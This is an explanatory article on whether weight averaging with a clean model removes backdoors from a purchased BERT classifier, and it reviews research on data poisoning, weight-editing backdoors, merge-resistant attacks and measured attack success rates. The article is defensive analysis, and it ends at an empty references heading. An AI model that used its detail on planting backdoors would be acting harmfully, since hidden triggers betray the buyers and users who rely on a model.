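# Does averaging a suspect neural network with a clean one remove hidden backdoors?

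## Backdoors, weight averaging and the buyer's problem

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a word, phrase, writing style or image pattern that an attacker chose in advance). The network works normally on every other input. Weight averaging, which takes the mean of the corresponding parameters of two or more networks, often weakens a backdoor and needs very little computation. Researchers proposed it as a defence in 2024, and it appeals to people who buy models from strangers.

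Suppose a company that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative buys a classifier from an outside supplier. This suspect model is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with further training on reviews. The company receives the model's roughly 110 million weights and can run it on any input, but it doesn't receive the training data and can't tell who had access to that data or to the weights. The company also owns a reference model, a second BERT classifier that its own staff trained on public film reviews and that it trusts. The reference model does the same job, but presumably less well on the company's kind of review, since otherwise the company would have little reason to buy another. An engineer suggests averaging the two models' weights and deploying the result.

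Many buyers are in this position. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes practitioners who take models from public platforms such as Hugging Face without knowing their origins. Many established defences need data these practitioners lack, such as the original training data or a trusted dataset for further training, while averaging needs only other models of the same kind.

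### How a backdoor gets in

The problem is older than large language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained network if it reaches a target accuracy on images the user has held back. They then built three traffic-sign detectors that would pass this test, each with a different sticker as its trigger: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. All three classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The user's held-back images contain no stickers, so testing on them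 would not reveal the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues planted these backdoors by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples and changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants. During ordinary training, the network then learns to associate the trigger with that answer.

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. This made large models look hard to attack, since even a tenth of a percent of a web-scale corpus is a great many documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the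 data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger string and ended in random tokens, so a model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Anthropic cautions in its account of the project that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for still larger models or for harder behaviours such as writing insecure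 code. The result is still bad news for the company with the review classifier, because even an honest supplier may have trained on a few hundred pages that somebody else planted.

An attacker who has a model's weights can insert a backdoor by editing them directly instead of tampering with the training data. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the link between trigger and output as a fact to store in a language model, and adds it by changing only a subset of the parameters. The edit needed 15 example texts and took about two minutes, and the attack then worked nearly every time.

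More recently, in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) had general-purpose language models edit the weights. They gave each model the target network's weights and a written instruction, but no task data and no permission to run the target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed six of about 235,000 parameters in a small digit classifier. The classifier then labelled every test digit with a white patch in the corner as a zero, while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 94.99%. Astra also changed 0.02% of the weights in a fine-tuned Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and again reached a success rate of 100%. The other four language models failed on Qwen. Wang and colleagues had no complete record of attempts, so their figures don't show how often such a request succeeds. The results do suggest that the number of weights an attacker changes is a poor guide to how much behaviour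 changes, which matters for a defence that operates on weights.

### Measuring a backdoor

Studies of backdoors often report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Researchers normally exclude inputs for which that output is already correct. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. A backdoor must score high on both to be useful to an attacker. These definitions have to be adapted for models that write text. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues measured how often the model switched from English to German after the trigger, and how often it stayed in English without it.

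The attack success rate is easy to misread because even a model with no backdoor scores above zero. It makes ordinary errors, and the trigger may change what the sentence means. Its score on the same triggered inputs is the clean-model floor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, which proposed averaging as a defence, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) measured this floor for five attacks on BERT. The task was to classify sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset of film reviews, and the attacker wanted every triggered review classified as negative.

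| Attack | What the attacker does to the review | Success rate, backdoored model | Success rate, clean model (the floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Inserts rare letter strings such as "cf" or "tq" | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | Inserts a fixed sentence, "I watched this movie" | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | Rephrases the review to fit a rare sentence structure | 95.7% | 16.8% |
| LWS (learnable word substitution) | Swaps words for synonyms that a trained model picks | 97.9% | 21.5% |
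| BITE | Works in several natural-looking words that lean towards the target label | 81.5% | 41.4% |

The clean model, which has no backdoor, classifies 8.6% of the BadNet reviews and 41.4% of the BITE reviews as negative. Much of the BITE figure seems to come from the way the attack rewrites reviews. In one of the paper's examples, a film that is brilliant when it hits its mark becomes a film that misses its mark and still feels special. A human reader could also be unsure whether that rewritten review is positive or negative.

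An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the floor for that trigger and task. Suppose a cleaning procedure leaves a rate of 45%. Against BITE, that is within four points of the floor, so the procedure has done nearly all it could. Against BadNet, it is about 36 points above the floor, so the backdoor still flips the classification of more than a third of the triggered reviews. The floor also varies by task. Arora and colleagues found that the rare letter strings that gave a floor of 8.6% on film reviews gave 33.3% on a dataset of offensive tweets and 0.6% on news topics.

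To measure the attack success rate, or the floor, the tester has to put the trigger into test inputs. The researchers can do that because they chose the trigger, but the company with the review classifier doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

### What averaging does to the weights

Few developers train a classifier from scratch. Most start from a base model pretrained on a large body of general text and fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller set of examples for their task. In the example, both of the company's classifiers come from the same base model, BERT as Google released it.

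Write B for the weights of the base model, S for those of the suspect model and R for those of the reference model. The averaged model M is

M = ½ (S + R)

and the mean runs parameter by parameter: if a certain weight is 0.80 in the suspect model and 0.60 in the reference model, it is 0.70 in the average. With n models, one adds up all n sets of weights and divides by n.

It helps to rewrite this in terms of what fine-tuning changed. The difference S − B, fine-tuned weights minus base weights, is the suspect model's task vector, and R − B is the reference model's. Then

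M = B + ½ (S − B) + ½ (R − B).

If the weight was 0.50 in the base model, fine-tuning moved it by 0.30 in one model and 0.10 in the other, so the averaged weight differs from its base value by 0.20. The formula keeps the base model's weights in full and adds half of each task vector.

Weight averaging requires every parameter in one model to have a counterpart in the other, so the two architectures must have the same layers and dimensions. Matching architectures are not enough, because two networks trained separately from random starting points can compute much the same function with their internal units in a different order, and the average of two unrelated units is usually useless. Using models fine-tuned from the same base avoids this problem, since fine-tuning tends to change each unit only slightly. Arora and colleagues also require the models to share a target output, so a sentiment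 classifier must be averaged with another sentiment classifier.

Engineers were averaging models well before anyone considered it a defence. According to *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), they first did it to make a single model generalise better, then found that merging several models fine-tuned independently on the same task improved performance on that task. This history explains the title of the 2024 paper. People merge models anyway, so Arora and colleagues call any resulting protection "a cost-free bonus".

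One more difference of weights will be needed. Let C be a clean model fine-tuned on the same task as the suspect model, in effect what the supplier would have delivered without the attack. The backdoor vector is S − C. In the most favourable case the reference model is identical to C, and the average becomes

M = C + ½ (S − C),

which is the clean model plus half of the backdoor vector. With ten models, nine of them identical to C, a tenth of the backdoor vector remains.

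Averaging dilutes the backdoor, which means that the backdoor's share of the weights shrinks, whether or not it still works. Removal concerns the network's behaviour, and requires the attack success rate to fall to the level of a clean model for every trigger the attacker could use, including triggers the buyer has never heard of. The company can count on dilution before running anything, because it follows from the arithmetic. The same arithmetic doesn't guarantee removal, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. Half a backdoor vector might produce the attacker's answer half the time, always or never. Writers on the subject easily move from claiming dilution to claiming removal, with words like "sanitize" or "neutralize", and the case for buying the averaged model depends on treating the two as the same.

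### The buyer's argument

Set out in full, the engineer's suggestion has five premises.

1. Averaging the suspect model with the reference model weakens any backdoor in the suspect model.
2. A weakened backdoor no longer works.
3. The reference model is clean.
4. The attacker did not plan for averaging.
5. The company can check the result.

Conclusion: the company may buy the averaged model, and somebody may certify it as free of backdoors.

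The opening premise, that averaging weakens the backdoor, has the best support. Arora and colleagues report an average cut of about 75% in the attack success rate, though mostly when several models were combined. Li and colleagues, in the module-switching paper, note that methods of this type typically need three to six models, and the company has two. The further claim that the backdoor no longer works after averaging needs separate evidence.

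The company's staff can vouch for the fine-tuning they did themselves but not for the base model, so they can't be sure the reference model is clean. A backdoor that entered during pretraining and survived both rounds of fine-tuning could be in both the suspect model and the reference model. Averaging them would not dilute it, because the formula above keeps B at full strength. The base model may also have inherent triggers, which *Backdoor Vectors* describes as natural weaknesses in a pretrained model that act as backdoors although nobody planted them.

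An adaptive attacker expects buyers to average models and prepares for it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack aimed at merged models. The attack still succeeded more than 87.5% of the time after averaging two models, which is what the company is considering, or three. It failed completely only with seven.

The company can measure clean accuracy and try any triggers it thinks of, but there are theoretical limits on doing better. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one restricted class of networks, with a frozen random first layer, a trainer can plant a secret that no test can reliably detect, even with access to every weight. Full access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee detection in general. The theorem doesn't settle the company's case,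 because BERT is outside that class and the secret works differently from a trigger word. It lets the trainer change any input a good deal while barely changing the output.

The five premises also conflict slightly. If the company had a test that caught every possible trigger, it could check the suspect model as delivered, and if the model passed, there would be no backdoor to remove. The engineer proposes averaging because the company has no such test, and it won't have one for the averaged model either.

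## Why averaging weakens a backdoor, and why weaker is not gone

Averaging with one clean reference model halves the backdoor vector. It also halves anything useful that only the suspect model contains.

### Skill and backdoor shrink together

The earlier formula with half a backdoor vector assumed a reference model identical to C, the classifier an honest supplier would have delivered. Real reference models differ from C. To see what happens to them, write the suspect model as a sum of three parts:

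S = B + t + v

Here B is the base model, t = C − B is the skill that honest fine-tuning would have added, and v = S − C is the backdoor vector. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, split an attacker's task vector in the same way. Each reference model is the base model plus a task vector of its own: B + r₁, B + r₂ and so on. Adding the suspect model to n − 1 reference models and dividing by n gives

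M = B + (1/n) t + (1/n) v + (1/n)(r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁).

Averaging again preserves the base model in full. The backdoor vector appears in only one of the n models, so averaging multiplies it by 1/n. Half of it remains with one reference model, a third with two, and a sixth with five.

The purchased skill t has the same coefficient, 1/n. If every reference model has exactly that skill, the r terms supply the rest and t returns to full strength. Any part of t that the reference models lack shrinks as much as the backdoor does. For the company with the review classifier, that part is the supplier's better handling of the company's own kind of review, which is what the company wanted to buy.

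How much accuracy a merged model loses depends on how similar the original models' tasks are. Zhu and colleagues merged six image classifiers, one of them backdoored, that all came from OpenAI's CLIP model but did different jobs. Separately, the six averaged 83.2% accuracy on their own tasks. The merged model averaged 63.6%, and its accuracy on traffic signs was 43.1%, against 94.3% for the specialist. They used task arithmetic, which adds up task vectors with a chosen weight, so these figures only indicate what plain averaging would do. The company's two classifiers do the same job and should lose far less. In *Backdoor Vectors*, which also used CLIP, Pawlak and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of task vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It was about 0.55 for models fine-tuned on the same dataset and close to 0 for models fine-tuned for different tasks.

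The company could also weight the two models unequally. If the suspect model's share is a, the average is (1 − a)R + aS. With only one reference model, a = 0.1 leaves a tenth of the backdoor vector, but also only a tenth of any skill the suspect model has and the reference model lacks. At a = 0 the backdoor is gone, but the average is just the reference model, which the company already owned.

The coefficient 1/n also depends on the reference models contributing nothing in the direction of v. If one of them carries the same backdoor, the coefficient doubles to 2/n. Even a different backdoor can help the attacker. When Pawlak and colleagues added the backdoor vector of one attack to that of another, the success rate of the original attack often rose. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in the random seed or the position of the trigger patch, and weaker when they differed in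 target class or dataset.

The backdoor vector v also includes ordinary variation between training runs, since even two clean runs on the same data end at different weights. If two task vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.55, their difference is almost as long as either one. The length of v is therefore a poor measure of the backdoor's strength.

### From weights to outputs in a two-layer network

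So far this is arithmetic on weights. A network's layers act on one another's outputs, so halving every change in the weights doesn't simply halve the change in the output. Li and colleagues work through the simplest case in the module-switching paper: a network with two layers and no nonlinear step between them. Each layer is a matrix, and the network turns an input x into W₂W₁x. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes the matrices by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. For simplicity, these changes carry only the backdoor and no new skill. Multiplying out gives

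(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + [W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁] + ΔW₂ΔW₁.

The product W₂W₁ is what the network computed before the attack, and the terms after it are the backdoor. Each term in the square brackets combines a change to one layer with the original weights of the other. The last term, called the second-order term, combines the changes to both layers.

Li and colleagues average two backdoored models, which leaves half of each model's bracket. The company's case is simpler. Let the other model be clean, with the original W₁ and W₂. The average then computes

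(W₂ + ½ΔW₂)(W₁ + ½ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + ½[W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁] + ¼ΔW₂ΔW₁.

For example, suppose the weights are single numbers, both originally 1, and both changes are 0.1. The backdoored network multiplies its input by 1.21, which is 1 + 0.2 + 0.01. The averaged network multiplies it by 1.1025, which is 1 + 0.1 + 0.0025. Averaging has halved the first-order term and reduced the second-order term to a quarter.

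Li and colleagues drop the second-order term from their analysis. This term represents the joint effect of the two changed layers, in which the first produces a new internal signal when the trigger appears and the second responds to it. A backdoor that worked only in this way would shrink to 1/n² with n models, much faster than the formula for weights suggests. Where the researchers measured the term, it was small. In simulated networks, it came to less than 4% of the bracket for backdoors of ordinary strength and 5–7% for exaggerated ones. They also checked products of attention matrices in RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, using models with real backdoors, and again found less than 4%.

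These percentages compare whole matrices, but a trigger is an unusual kind of input, and a term that is small overall could matter more for that input. So the measurements make the simplification reasonable, but they don't show that the term is negligible for every trigger.

The same paper reports simulations of 1,000 pairs of two-layer networks, including networks with nonlinear steps. Averaging two backdoored networks moved the output away from both backdoors' directions and left the original behaviour mostly intact. But the measure compares only direction, not size. If one of the two networks is clean, averaging halves the backdoor's contribution without changing its direction, so the measure would show almost no improvement. The simulations are therefore better evidence for averaging two networks with different backdoors than for averaging a suspect network with a clean one, which is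 what the company is considering.

Deep networks have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so no exact expansion this short exists. There is an approximate rule for models fine-tuned from the same base, which researchers call cross-task linearity: at each layer, the internal values of the averaged model are close to the average of the two models' internal values. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on the error. For a mixture with share a of one model and 1 − a of the other, the error is at most

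a(1 − a) λ d² / 2,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and λ is a cap on the curvature, meaning how quickly the output's slope changes along the straight line between the models. The factor a(1 − a) is largest for an equal average, at 0.25, and drops to 0.09 when one model gets a tenth of the weight. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the limit. The company would need a value for λ to get a guarantee out of this, and for a model with 110 million weights a reliable cap is hard to obtain. The theorem is more useful as an explanation of why averaging weights often acts like averaging outputs, and of why it does so less reliably for models that have moved far apart.

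### Half a backdoor can still change the answer

Even if the rule holds well and averaging halves the backdoor's effect on the output, the attack can still succeed, because a classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the one with the highest score, no matter how small its lead.

Suppose an attacker wants a positive review that contains the trigger to be classified as "negative". Without the backdoor, "positive" would lead by a margin m. The trigger adds p to the score for "negative", so the attack succeeds when p is greater than m. After averaging with n − 1 clean models that have the same margin, the attack succeeds when p/n is greater than m.

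In an invented example, the trigger adds 10 points and four reviews have margins of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Reference models | Share of the backdoor left | Points the trigger adds | Margins it overcomes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 100% |
| One | 1/2 | 5 | 2, 4 | 50% |
| Two | 1/3 | 3.3 | 2 | 25% |
| Five | 1/6 | 1.7 | None | 0% |

Halving the backdoor halves the success rate here only because the margins are evenly spaced. If all four margins were 4, one reference model would not lower the success rate, since 5 is still more than 4, but a second would stop the attack completely. If all four were 6, one reference model would be enough to stop it. The success rate depends on how the margins are spread out, so it can't be predicted from the coefficient 1/n alone.

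A trigger that added 40 points would also score the 100% shown in the top row, before averaging. After averaging with five reference models, it would still add 6.7 points and flip three of the four reviews. An attacker who expects averaging therefore has a reason to make the trigger stronger than the delivered model requires, and nobody could detect the extra strength from that model's success rate.

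The 0% in the bottom row also needs care, because it depends on the test reviews as well as the model. It covers four reviews, and a fifth with a margin of 1 would still flip. The attack success rate is an average over whichever reviews the tester used, but an attacker can write lukewarm ones with small margins.

The threshold also helps the buyer. The model needs only a positive margin to classify an ordinary review correctly, so averaging can weaken the skill stored in its weights without lowering clean accuracy much. This is probably part of why averaged models so often do well on clean data.

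### The measured curve

Pawlak and colleagues measured something close to this example on real networks. *Backdoor Vectors* describes how they took a clean CLIP image classifier and added the backdoor vector in growing amounts:

C + λv.

Here λ sets the strength of the backdoor and is unrelated to the curvature above. At λ = 0 the model is clean, and at λ = 1 it is fully backdoored. As λ increased, accuracy on ordinary images stayed stable while the attack success rate rose sharply.

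Averaging moves a model down this curve. If the reference models are identical to C, an average of n models has λ = 1/n, so the company's one reference model gives λ = 1/2. This would halve the backdoor's success rate if the rate fell in proportion to λ. On a steep curve, however, most of the fall happens within a narrow range of λ. Averaging with one reference model may nearly eliminate the backdoor if that range lies above 1/2, or have almost no effect if it lies below.

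The range varies from attack to attack. When the researchers merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones (λ = 0.1), a simple fixed patch succeeded on only about 0.2% of test images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. In a merge of six models that gave the backdoored one a weight of 0.2, the rate was still only 0.25%, so the steep part of the curve for that patch must lie at higher weights. But a patch that the attacker had optimised against the base model succeeded on 27% of images at a weight of 0.1. A buyer therefore can't predict an attack's success rate from the number of reference models alone.

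If accuracy barely changes between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the buyer can't tell from accuracy where on the curve an averaged model sits.

### When the averaged model is still usable

The average of two good sets of weights could easily be useless, so the success of averaging needs an explanation. Researchers study this using the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse and that training is meant to reduce. The mixtures (1 − a)R + aS, with a running from 0 to 1, form a straight line between the two models, and the equal average is the midpoint. The two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the whole line. The usual measure of failure is the loss barrier, the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of the two original models.

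Two models with a shared origin are likely to have a low barrier between them. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) recounts earlier work in which a low-loss line almost always joined two models branched from the same partly trained model. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two likely reasons why fine-tuned models are good candidates for such a connection: they share a very long period of pretraining and differ only by a short further update, and large networks seem easier to connect this way. It adds that the connection is not guaranteed for arbitrary fine-tuned models.

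The company's two classifiers both come from Google's BERT, so their average will probably work on ordinary reviews. Linear mode connectivity doesn't show that averaging removes the backdoor, because researchers measure the loss on ordinary data. The attacker designed the suspect model, S, to disagree with the reference model, R, on triggered reviews. The answer has to switch from the attacker's to the correct one somewhere on the line from S to R, but linear mode connectivity doesn't imply that it switches before the midpoint. Connectivity does support the vector arithmetic. *Backdoor Vectors* lists among its limitations that adding task vectors makes sense only where models are linearly connected.

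Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured how badly averaging fails for independently trained models. They took pairs of public models with the same architecture and compared the loss barriers when the models were mixed directly and when they were first aligned in several ways.

| Method | ViT-Large (images) | Pythia, 160 million parameters (text) | Pythia, 1 billion parameters (text) |
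|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Random guessing among ViT-Large's 1,000 image categories gives a loss of about 6.9, so a barrier of 6.47 means that the worst mixture of the two models does about as badly as guessing. For the larger Pythia model, a barrier of 4.60 means that the probability of the correct next word or word fragment falls about a hundredfold in the worst mixture.

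Alignment is meant to undo the mismatch between internal units that makes such averages fail. Reordering a network's units, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change its output. Transformers, the family that includes BERT, also allow reordering of their attention heads and certain rotations of their internal values. Weight matching uses the rearrangement that makes two models' weights most alike, and it hardly helped in these experiments. Learned matching uses data to adjust the rearrangement until mixtures of the two models have a low loss. The dual version, which is Li and Shen's own, adjusts both models at once instead of fitting one to the other. It kept ViT-Large above 69% accuracy along the whole line between the two models. Alignment is only a partial remedy, since barriers stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but were much higher for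 OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size.

Aligning two models does not weaken a backdoor. The rearranged suspect model gives the same output as before on every input, including triggered ones, so only the averaging afterwards dilutes the backdoor. Skipping the alignment could still ruin the average and make the test result very misleading. If the averaged model labels every review "positive" and the attacker wants "negative", the attack success rate is 0%, but the model is worthless as a classifier. The company should therefore find out whether the supplier started from Google's BERT or only from a model with the same layers and dimensions.

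## What averaging achieved against ordinary backdoors

The arithmetic gives the share of the backdoor vector that an average keeps, but only experiments can show how often the trigger still works. The attackers in the experiments below did not prepare for averaging, so the results show the favourable case for the buyer.

### Earlier repairs that relied on clean data

Methods from before the 2024 proposal also mixed weights to disable backdoors, but they combined the mixing with some training on trusted data.

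Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, started with two backdoored image classifiers and looked for a curved path between their weights along which the loss on clean images stayed low. Every point on such a path is a complete network. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two classifiers, the path is

φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂,

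where t runs from 0 to 1. The researchers trained θ, a third set of weights, on a limited number of clean images so that networks all along the path would classify well. They then picked a network near one end. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they used 2,500 clean images. The network at t = 0.1 got 88% of ordinary images right, and the attack success rate was 1.1%, down from nearly 100%.

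At t = 0.1 the formula multiplies w₁ by 0.81, θ by 0.18 and w₂ by 0.01. The backdoor failed even though w₁, a backdoored model, had a weight of about four-fifths, compared with one-half in an equal average. Both classifiers had learned from the same poisoned images, so a plain average of the two would probably have kept the backdoor. The repair must have come from θ, which training could move in any direction, including one that counteracts the trigger.

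Zhao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a backdoored CIFAR-10 model on the same 2,500 images without using the path. The attack success rate fell to 1.5%, though clean accuracy was lower, at 84%. The path made a bigger difference on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% with the path. Adding random noise to the weights ruined the CIFAR-10 classifiers, reducing clean accuracy to below 25%, while the attack success rate stayed above 90%. Disturbing the weights is evidently not enough to disable a backdoor, and the direction of the change matters a great deal.

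Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used the base model as the reference. For each weight in a backdoored BERT classifier, they randomly chose either the backdoored value or Google's original one, then fine-tuned the mixture on a small clean dataset. This has a similar effect on the task vector to averaging, although it takes each weight from one model instead of averaging the two. Resetting half the weights to Google's values removes about half of the changes that carry the skill and about half of those that carry the backdoor. The fine-tuning then restores the skill.

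They also reset 200 word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. They chose those that had moved furthest from Google's values relative to how common the word was. In one SST-2 model, the trigger word scored 0.44 on this measure and every other word scored below 0.1.

Across seven attacks on SST-2, the full procedure cut the mean attack success rate from 100% to 16.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning without the mixing left every attack at 100%. The clean dataset had only 64 examples, too few to train a good classifier directly from BERT, since doing so gave only 76.1% accuracy. In the procedure's one conspicuous failure, a trigger word planted in a classifier of IMDB film reviews still worked 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues evaluated mixing and fine-tuning together, so their results don't show what mixing would achieve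 alone.

### One clean model compared with six models

Arora and colleagues did without both the clean data and the extra training. In their main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the SST-2 training examples, and the clean and backdoored BERT models all trained for three epochs (passes through the data). They first averaged each of five backdoored models separately with one clean model, which is the engineer's plan, and then averaged all six models together.

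| Attack | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All six models averaged | Clean model (the floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging with one clean model weakened all five backdoors but removed none. The mean attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 51.3%, a relative drop of 46%. Conditions were better than the company could expect, because the clean model was trained on the same film reviews as the backdoored ones. Clean accuracy didn't fall, and was about 93% for every averaged model.

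Subtracting a clean model's success rate gives a better idea of how much of each backdoor survived. BadNet raised the rate 91.4 points above this floor, and 50.7 of those points (55%) remained after averaging with one clean model. The remaining share was 58% for LWS, 41% for BITE, 32% for InsertSent and 28% for Syntactic. Averaging kept exactly half of the backdoor vector each time, so the variation presumably reflects different margins.

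The paper's headline reduction of about 75% comes from averaging six models, five of which had backdoors. Each attack used a different trigger, so each backdoor was present in only one of the six models. For example, the LWS model had never learned to react to BadNet's triggers, "cf" and "tq", so it served as a nearly clean reference against BadNet, and vice versa. The one clean model contributed little beyond being another model in the average. When the researchers left it out and averaged the five backdoored models, the attack success rates were only slightly higher, ranging from 4.0% for InsertSent to 48.6% for BITE.

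The headline also covers three other datasets: OLID (offensive tweets), AG News (news topics) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). Over all four datasets, the mean attack success rate was 95.4% before averaging and 25.7% afterwards, against a floor of 19.6%, the clean model's own rate. A cut of about 75% understates the six-model result, because most of what remains is ordinary error. On AG News the mean after averaging was 2.8%, against a floor of 2.1%. On OLID it was 50.5%, but the clean model itself scored 42.4%. The clearest shortfall was on QNLI, where the mean was 26.5% against a floor of 15.4%, and LWS still succeeded 31.5% of the time, more than twice its floor of 14.0%.

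The headline result greatly overstates the protection for a buyer with only one reference model, which also affects the paper's comparison with other defences. On SST-2, the six-model average left a mean attack success rate of 23.1%, lower than any of the four rival methods. Averaging with one clean model left 51.3%, higher than at least two of them. DAN, the best of the four, left 29.4%. It compares a network's internal values for each input with those for known clean inputs and rejects inputs that look abnormal. Z-Defense, which searches the training data for suspicious phrases and deletes the examples that contain them, left 39.6%.

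The comparison also isn't entirely fair to averaging, because the company can't use Z-Defense without the supplier's training data, and Arora and colleagues object that DAN needs to know how many of the inputs contain triggers. ONION would be easier for the company to use. It deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context, but attacks still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

### One clean model on other tasks

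Li and colleagues later measured plain averaging as a baseline for their module-switching method, which assembles a network from parts of several models. They tested RoBERTa-large on SST-2, AG News and MNLI. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Before averaging, every attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. The next table gives the success rates after averaging with one clean model, and the floor in brackets.

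| Attack | SST-2 (film reviews) | MNLI (pairs of sentences) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.3% (4.1%) | 47.8% (12.3%) | 65.4% (1.9%) |
| InsertSent | 5.5% (2.2%) | 23.2% (12.6%) | 56.6% (0.5%) |
| LWS | 43.3% (12.8%) | 65.6% (26.4%) | 14.0% (0.5%) |
| Syntactic | 24.9% (16.5%) | 47.0% (36.9%) | 36.4% (1.1%) |

On film reviews, the RoBERTa-large results are 14 to 29 points better than the BERT results, although the attacks and the dataset are the same. RoBERTa-large is about three times the size of BERT, but its pretraining was also different, and the two teams' set-ups may have differed in ways that affected the results. Size may therefore not be the reason for the improvement.

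Averaging six BERT models came closest to removing the backdoors on AG News, where BadNet succeeded only 1.0% of the time and InsertSent 0.7%. But when the suspect model was averaged with just one clean RoBERTa model on that dataset, both attacks still worked more than half the time. Good results from averaging six models are evidently a poor guide to how well averaging two will work on the same task.

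The table also shows that no trigger is consistently easy or hard to suppress. InsertSent nearly disappeared on film reviews and remained strong on news, while LWS did the reverse. InsertSent's results may differ partly because its trigger sentence was not the same on every dataset. "I watched this movie" is ordinary text in a film review, and a clean model has seen many similar phrases in both positive and negative reviews. Arora and colleagues used "no cross, no crown" for the other datasets, which would be strange in a news story. That phrase has no particular effect on a clean model's output, so the clean model might do less to offset what remains of the trigger's effect. Nobody has tested this explanation.

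MNLI has only 285 triggered test examples, so differences of a few points in that column mean little. The other differences are too large to be due to chance.

Results were more encouraging for image classifiers. Li and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a network in the same general family as BERT, on CIFAR-10 and again averaged it with one clean model.

| Attack | What the trigger is | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Floor |
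|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | A small digital patch | 96.3% | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | 84.7% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| BATT | A transformation of the whole image | 99.9% | 19.4% | 7.7% |
| PhysicalBA | An object in the picture | 89.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

By the usual measure, averaging completely removed WaNet and PhysicalBA, at least for the triggers and images tested. However, the floor for this measure, which is how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer, is oddly high. The clean model labelled about 10% of the triggered images "automobile", although a classifier with 98.8% accuracy should hardly ever mistake a ship or a frog for a car because of a patch. A rate of 10% would be expected if the triggered images included real cars, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. This is only a suspicion, because Li and colleagues describe a test set without cars.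 If it is correct, the true floor is close to zero and the 19.4% for BadNet corresponds to roughly one successful attack in ten, but the conclusion about WaNet and PhysicalBA stays the same.

In all of these experiments, the clean and backdoored models learned the same task from the same dataset, so the backdoored model had little to add, and someone who had the clean one would have had little reason to buy it. On SST-2, the clean RoBERTa model classified 95.9% of ordinary reviews correctly, and its averages with backdoored models classified 96.0% or 96.1% correctly. Averaging the clean model with the BadNet one would have gained the buyer 0.2 points of accuracy but raised the attack's success rate from 4.1% to 39.3%.

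### References from other datasets

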